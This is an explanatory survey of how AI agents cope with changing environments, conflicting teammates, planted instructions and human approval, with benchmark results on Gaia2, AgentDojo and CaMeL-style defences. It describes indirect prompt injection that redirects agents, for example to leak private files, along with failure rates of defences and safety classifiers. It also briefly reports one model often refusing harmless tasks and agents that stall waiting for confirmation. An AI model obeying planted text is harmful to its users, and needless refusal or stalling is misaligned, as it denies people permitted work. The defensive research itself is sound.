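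- *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) limits how rational the adversary can be, by rewarding both learners for keeping some randomness in their behaviour.
- *Taming the Adversary* (2026) divides the harm the adversary causes by the square of the disturbance it uses. If a push of strength 1 costs the agent 3 points, it scores 3/1 = 3. A push of strength 3 that costs 18 points scores only 18/9 = 2, so the adversary prefers the smaller push.
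- *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restricts attacks so that the agent can still earn a reward despite them.

A fixed cap can be a poor choice. In the last of these papers, agents trained against attacks of one strength did well at that strength but not against much weaker or stronger ones. Varying the strength at random gave broader protection, and the reward-preserving method gave the best balance between performance with and without attacks.

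A limit on strength is still an assumption about the opponent, and if it is wrong, the agent will be unprepared. A limit also doesn't rule out clever attacks. The Go adversaries, for example, could only place a stone or pass, like any other player. Some real opponents, such as people who plant instructions for software agents to read, also have good reasons to search for weaknesses.

An agent that beats its training partner may have learned only that partner's habits, so a designer can test it against an opponent it did not meet in training. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) does this by freezing each trained agent and then training a new adversary against it, much as Tseng and colleagues did in Go.

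## Software agents in environments that others change

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions and carries them out by calling tools, such as an email client, a web browser or a code editor. Outside events can ruin its task. A meeting may move or a service may fail while the agent is working. Another agent may change a file they share. Someone may also plant text in an email or a web page, hoping that the agent will read it and obey. Only planted text involves an opponent, so the three problems need different kinds of protection.

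### Events that do not wait for the agent

Many tests of software agents pause the environment while the agent thinks. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Meta in which the environment keeps changing. The agent works in a simulated smartphone with 12 apps and 101 tools. People wrote 800 of the 1,120 scenarios, and the other 320 are variants with added difficulties, such as tools that fail at random.

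Each scenario has its own schedule of events. If the model takes 90 seconds to choose an action, the simulated clock moves forward 90 seconds, and the events scheduled for that period occur. The agent sees new notifications just before its next decision. A checking program compares every change the agent made with a solution that a person wrote in advance. The agent can read without limit, but it has to make all the right changes, and make them on time where timing matters.

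In an "Adaptability" task from the *Gaia2* conference slides, the agent has to schedule a call with Kaitlyn for the next morning and one with Adelaide for Friday, and deal with any changes. Adelaide then cancels, and Kaitlyn moves her call to Friday. The agent has to notice both messages, correct the calendar and ask Adelaide for another time. In a typical "Time" task, the agent asks some colleagues who will order a cab, and orders one itself if nobody has answered after three minutes.

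The table shows some of the first scores, from September 2025. "Execution" tasks require a long series of actions but no reaction to events.

| Model | Execution | Adaptability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 31.9% | 19.2% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 52.7% | 30.2% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 69.2% | 40.4% | 0.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.9% | 38.1% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2% | 17.5% | 7.3% |

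With more reasoning, GPT-5 did better on Execution and Adaptability tasks but worse on Time tasks. When Froger and colleagues stopped the clock while the models were thinking, GPT-5 with high reasoning rose from 0% to 34.4% on the Time tasks, and Claude 4 Sonnet rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. So GPT-5 could work out what to do in about a third of the Time tasks, but acted too late. Froger and colleagues suggest that agents should think briefly about routine steps and save longer reasoning for hard ones. *The World Won't Wait* (2026) explores a related idea in real-time games, where a slow model's reasoning guides a fast model that never has to wait for it.

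As of June 2026, Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* listed no model submitted after September 2025. The newest scores come from *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested mid-sized models on 128 of Gaia2's scenarios. The paper compared a single agent with a team in which a main agent hands parts of the task to helpers. Helpers in most such teams keep the same instructions and tools until they finish, but in this team a helper that runs into trouble can pause, report what has changed and ask for a different goal, different tools or more steps.

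| Model doing the work | Adaptability: single agent | Adaptability: team | Time: single agent | Time: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 21.9% | 43.8% | 21.9% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28.1% | 31.3% | 25.0% | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37.5% | 46.9% | 28.1% | 28.1% |

Even the single agents scored about three times as high on Time as the best models of 2025, though this comparison is rough because they were tested on fewer scenarios. The benefit of the team is less certain. Each percentage comes from only 32 scenarios, and Gemini 3 Flash was the main agent in every team, so the DeepSeek models had help from a second model. When Gemini did both jobs, the team solved one more Adaptability scenario than the single agent, but four more Time scenarios.

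Plans fixed in advance did much worse. AutoAgents, an older system that sets up its helpers and their work before starting, solved none of the Adaptability scenarios with any of the three models. When helpers were checked at fixed intervals, more frequent checks improved Adaptability scores but reduced overall success, because they could interrupt work that was going well. When Feng and colleagues took away a helper's tools at random, their team of agents recovered 92% of the time, after an average delay of 1.67 steps.

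Replanning often failed to protect the underwater vehicle because a ship could destroy it before it had a new plan. Moving a meeting seldom does lasting damage, so a software agent that notices the change can usually still fix any problems it causes.

Newer models still often fail to notice or use new information. *Async-RBench* (2026) measures how well agents respond to results that arrive while they are busy with something else. Over eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 45.1 out of 100 and GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 31.1. Claude's performance depended heavily on the scenario, with scores ranging from 15.5 to 80.5.

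### Agents that change each other's work

Companies increasingly have several agents work on the same project at once. *Position* (2026), a paper on such teams, gives an example with two coding agents. One writes code that calls a function named f_A, while the other renames that function func_A when tidying the file that contains it. Each change is correct by itself, but together they break the program. Human programmers have the same problem, but *Position* argues that it is worse for language models because they think for a long time between reading a file and changing it, which gives others more time to change the file first.

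*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) reports that when teams of agents divided up the work themselves, agents wrote to the same file at the same time, overwrote one another's work, and started on functions before the parts they depended on were ready. These teams failed more tests along the way than teams with assigned tasks.

An agent may not be able to detect this kind of damage by testing its own work. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) ran the same tests on two agents' changes separately and then together. On 12 tasks built around helper functions in Django, a web framework, the changes interfered with each other 97% of the time, even though the merging software found no conflict in the text. When one agent received an ideal message about what the other had done, 82% of the failures disappeared, so most of the damage came from missing information rather than poor programming.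 The tasks were designed to cause interference, so the 97% figure does not measure how common it is in practice, and real agents would have to write the helpful message themselves.

*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) proposes a check that needs no messages. Every file has a version number that goes up with each change. The system accepts an agent's edit only if

$$v_{\text{seen}}(f) = v_{\text{now}}(f) \quad \text{for every file } f \text{ the agent has read}$$

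Suppose the first agent read version 3 of the file containing f_A, and the second agent's renaming then created version 4. The system rejects the first agent's edit, so the first agent has to read the file again and finds the new name.

The rule doesn't cover the reverse order. If the first agent saves its code before the renaming, and the second agent has never read that code, both edits pass but the program breaks. The combined program would still need tests.

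A simpler remedy is to lock a file while an agent uses it, but then the other agents have to wait. Each agent can also work on a separate copy, but according to *CodeCRDT* (2025), this leaves 15% to 30% of conflicts for a merge at the end that takes a lot of work. CodeCRDT instead lets agents see one another's edits as they appear, so that they can skip finished work and avoid work in progress. This prevents conflicts over the same text, but changes can still clash in meaning, as with the renamed function.

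### Planted instructions

An agent receives both its user's request and the contents of an email as text, and the language model behind it may not reliably tell which one to obey. An outsider who can put text where the agent will read it may therefore be able to redirect the agent, for example by getting it to send private files to a stranger. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

*AgentDojo* (2024) is a widely used test of defences against instructions that attackers plant in the material an agent reads. It has 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill or arranging a trip, and 629 attack cases. A good defence stops the attacks and still lets the agent complete the ordinary tasks.

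*NOMOS* (2026) compared several defences on one part of AgentDojo. Without a defence, 46.5% of attacks succeeded. Marking untrusted text as untrusted reduced the rate to 36.5%, and repeating the user's request after that text reduced it to 31.9%. Both measures barely affected performance on ordinary tasks, but they only encourage the model to be careful and don't limit what it can do if it falls for the planted text.

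Limiting what the agent could do was more effective. When the agent had only the tools that seemed necessary for its task, 11.8% of attacks succeeded. But this sometimes removed a tool the agent needed, and the agent completed 58% of ordinary tasks instead of 79%. NOMOS turns written rules into checks on each action, much like a shield. It stopped every attack, and the agent completed about 71% of ordinary tasks.

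### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, a design from 2025, goes further and keeps untrusted text away from the model that makes the decisions. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

1. A planning model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program that specifies every action the agent may take.
2. The program runs and collects emails, web pages or other material. It stores them without showing them to the planning model.
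3. If the task requires understanding this material, for example to summarise it, a second model reads it. This model has no tools, so it can only return an answer.
4. Before each action, the system checks where the data came from and whether the action may use it.

Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise some meeting notes and send the summary to a colleague, and someone has planted an instruction in the notes. The second model may be fooled into writing a bad summary, but the plan contains only one message to one colleague, and nothing in the notes can add another.

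The check in the last step works by labelling data. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual rules. Anything derived from untrusted data is itself untrusted, and anything derived from two documents may go only to people who may read both. For example, if Ana, Ben and Chloe can read one report and Ben, Chloe and Dan can read another, a summary of both may go only to Ben and Chloe.

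Fixing the plan without these checks is not always enough. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports tests with one model in which 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against CaMeL when the checks were off. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer ordinary tasks.

### What the defence costs

*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, tested CaMeL on all of AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw's own agent completed 59. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that undefended agents completed 73% to 89% of the same tasks with four of the five models they tried. These were separate experiments, so the difference is only a rough guide to how much CaMeL reduces task completion.

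Peters-Gill and colleagues also compared the same models with and without CaMeL on 112 tasks about industrial equipment. CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Stronger models are probably better at writing a plan that covers what might happen.

Most of the lost tasks failed because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. If a search shows that another step is needed, an ordinary agent takes it, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its plan already allows for it. The defence against planted text therefore makes the agent worse at handling ordinary surprises, which Gaia2 shows were already difficult.

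Planning an agent's actions in advance lowers task completion most on websites, where the agent often can't know what the next page will look like. *Secure-CUA* (2026) tested this with 400 tasks, three models and five repetitions. Undefended agents completed 55% of the tasks, and a version of CaMeL completed 13%. Secure-CUA also chooses its actions before reading untrusted content, but only one step at a time, and it completed 54%. However, planning this way lets untrusted content have a limited influence on what the agent does next. These runs contained no attacks, so the claim that Secure-CUA is secure depends on a proof about an idealised version of the system.

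Some requests make separating instructions from data ineffective. If a user tells the agent to open a document and do what it says, whoever wrote the document controls the agent with the user's permission. According to *The LLMbda Calculus*, four independently built systems failed on the same few cases, including one of this kind, which suggests a limit to the approach itself.

### Instructions that pass between agents

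CaMeL can also fail when agents work in teams. Suppose one agent fetches a customer's message, treats it as untrusted, and asks a second agent to forward a summary. The second agent receives the summary as part of its instructions, so its planning model treats any planted text as if it came from the user.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels. They tested both versions on AgentDojo tasks adapted for teams, with 949 attacks per model.

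| Model | Attacks that succeeded: no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL with separate channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The separate channels lowered success in the industrial tasks by about another 3 percentage points. The table shows little need for CaMeL with the newest models, which resisted nearly all these attacks unaided, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against relying on that. The attacks were not designed for these models, and in a large public competition, people who could adapt their attacks succeeded against every leading model tested. Flash Lite's low figure may reflect weakness rather than good judgement, because it completed only 28% of ordinary tasks and may have been unable to carry out many of the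 planted instructions. Fable 5 often refused harmless tasks, perhaps because the test resembled an attack.

Laboratories report similar results for their own products. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 attacks ten times each on every model. None succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with its automatic safety check on. Without the check, 0.09% succeeded on average. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, 5.8% succeeded with a similar check and 19% without it.

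The testers developed the attacks against an older Claude model, which would normally make them more dangerous to Claude than to competing models, but newer Claude models may have learned to resist this type of attack. The test used software from July 2026, and OpenAI has since updated its check. The test also covered only 72 situations, so zero successes in 720 attempts doesn't rule out an attack that works every time in another situation.

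### Asking a person first

Many agents ask their user for permission before they do anything that could cause harm. The user can then refuse a bad action, whether it resulted from planted text, the agent's own mistake or something else. This works only if the user is there to answer and reads the request.

Some agents stop when no one is available to answer them. In tests for *AgentDyn* (2026), agents completed far fewer tasks because they often paused to ask for confirmation, and the researchers had to tell them to carry on without asking. This is another form of freezing, like that of the Waymo cars that waited at dark junctions for a remote employee.

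Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission requests they answer. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show that people have stopped reading them. To test whether people notice dangerous requests, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

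Anthropic's separate automatic classifier, which reviews each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands. People refused only 6 that it missed, so using both would have stopped 943. Anthropic sells the product and ran the study, and testers may be less careful in a practice environment than with their own files. Still, the gap between the classifier and the testers is too large for these problems to explain easily.

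Independent research also suggests that people stop paying attention to approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that poor user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request didn't make clear what would happen. For instance, a user may approve running a script without knowing what it does. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that a vendor shouldn't take repeated approval as a sign of trust, because it may only reflect fatigue or a deadline.

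One way to improve approval requests is to make them less often but about bigger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than safety, but they show that people read the plans. The timing of requests also matters. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming at intermediate points cut the time to finish a task by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred it to confirming only at the end.

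Data labels can also reduce the number of requests for approval, because the agent needs to ask only when an action would break a rule. On AgentDojo, Kolluri and colleagues found that basic labelling cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of completed tasks. Their own agent, Prudentia, takes the rules into account when it plans. Compared with an earlier agent with labels, it reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9, and it completed up to 9% more tasks when it could not ask for approval.

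Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of text instead of approving each action that follows from it. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user answers one request instead of ten. But the agent then trusts the whole email, so a user who vouches for it without reading it carefully lets through any instruction that someone has planted there.

In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing most permission requests in Claude Code with its classifier by default on several plans. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the study with paid testers. In a separate test by Apollo Research, a safety company, it missed 7% of deliberately difficult attacks after Anthropic had strengthened it. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's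 actions when high-stakes changes to live systems are involved.
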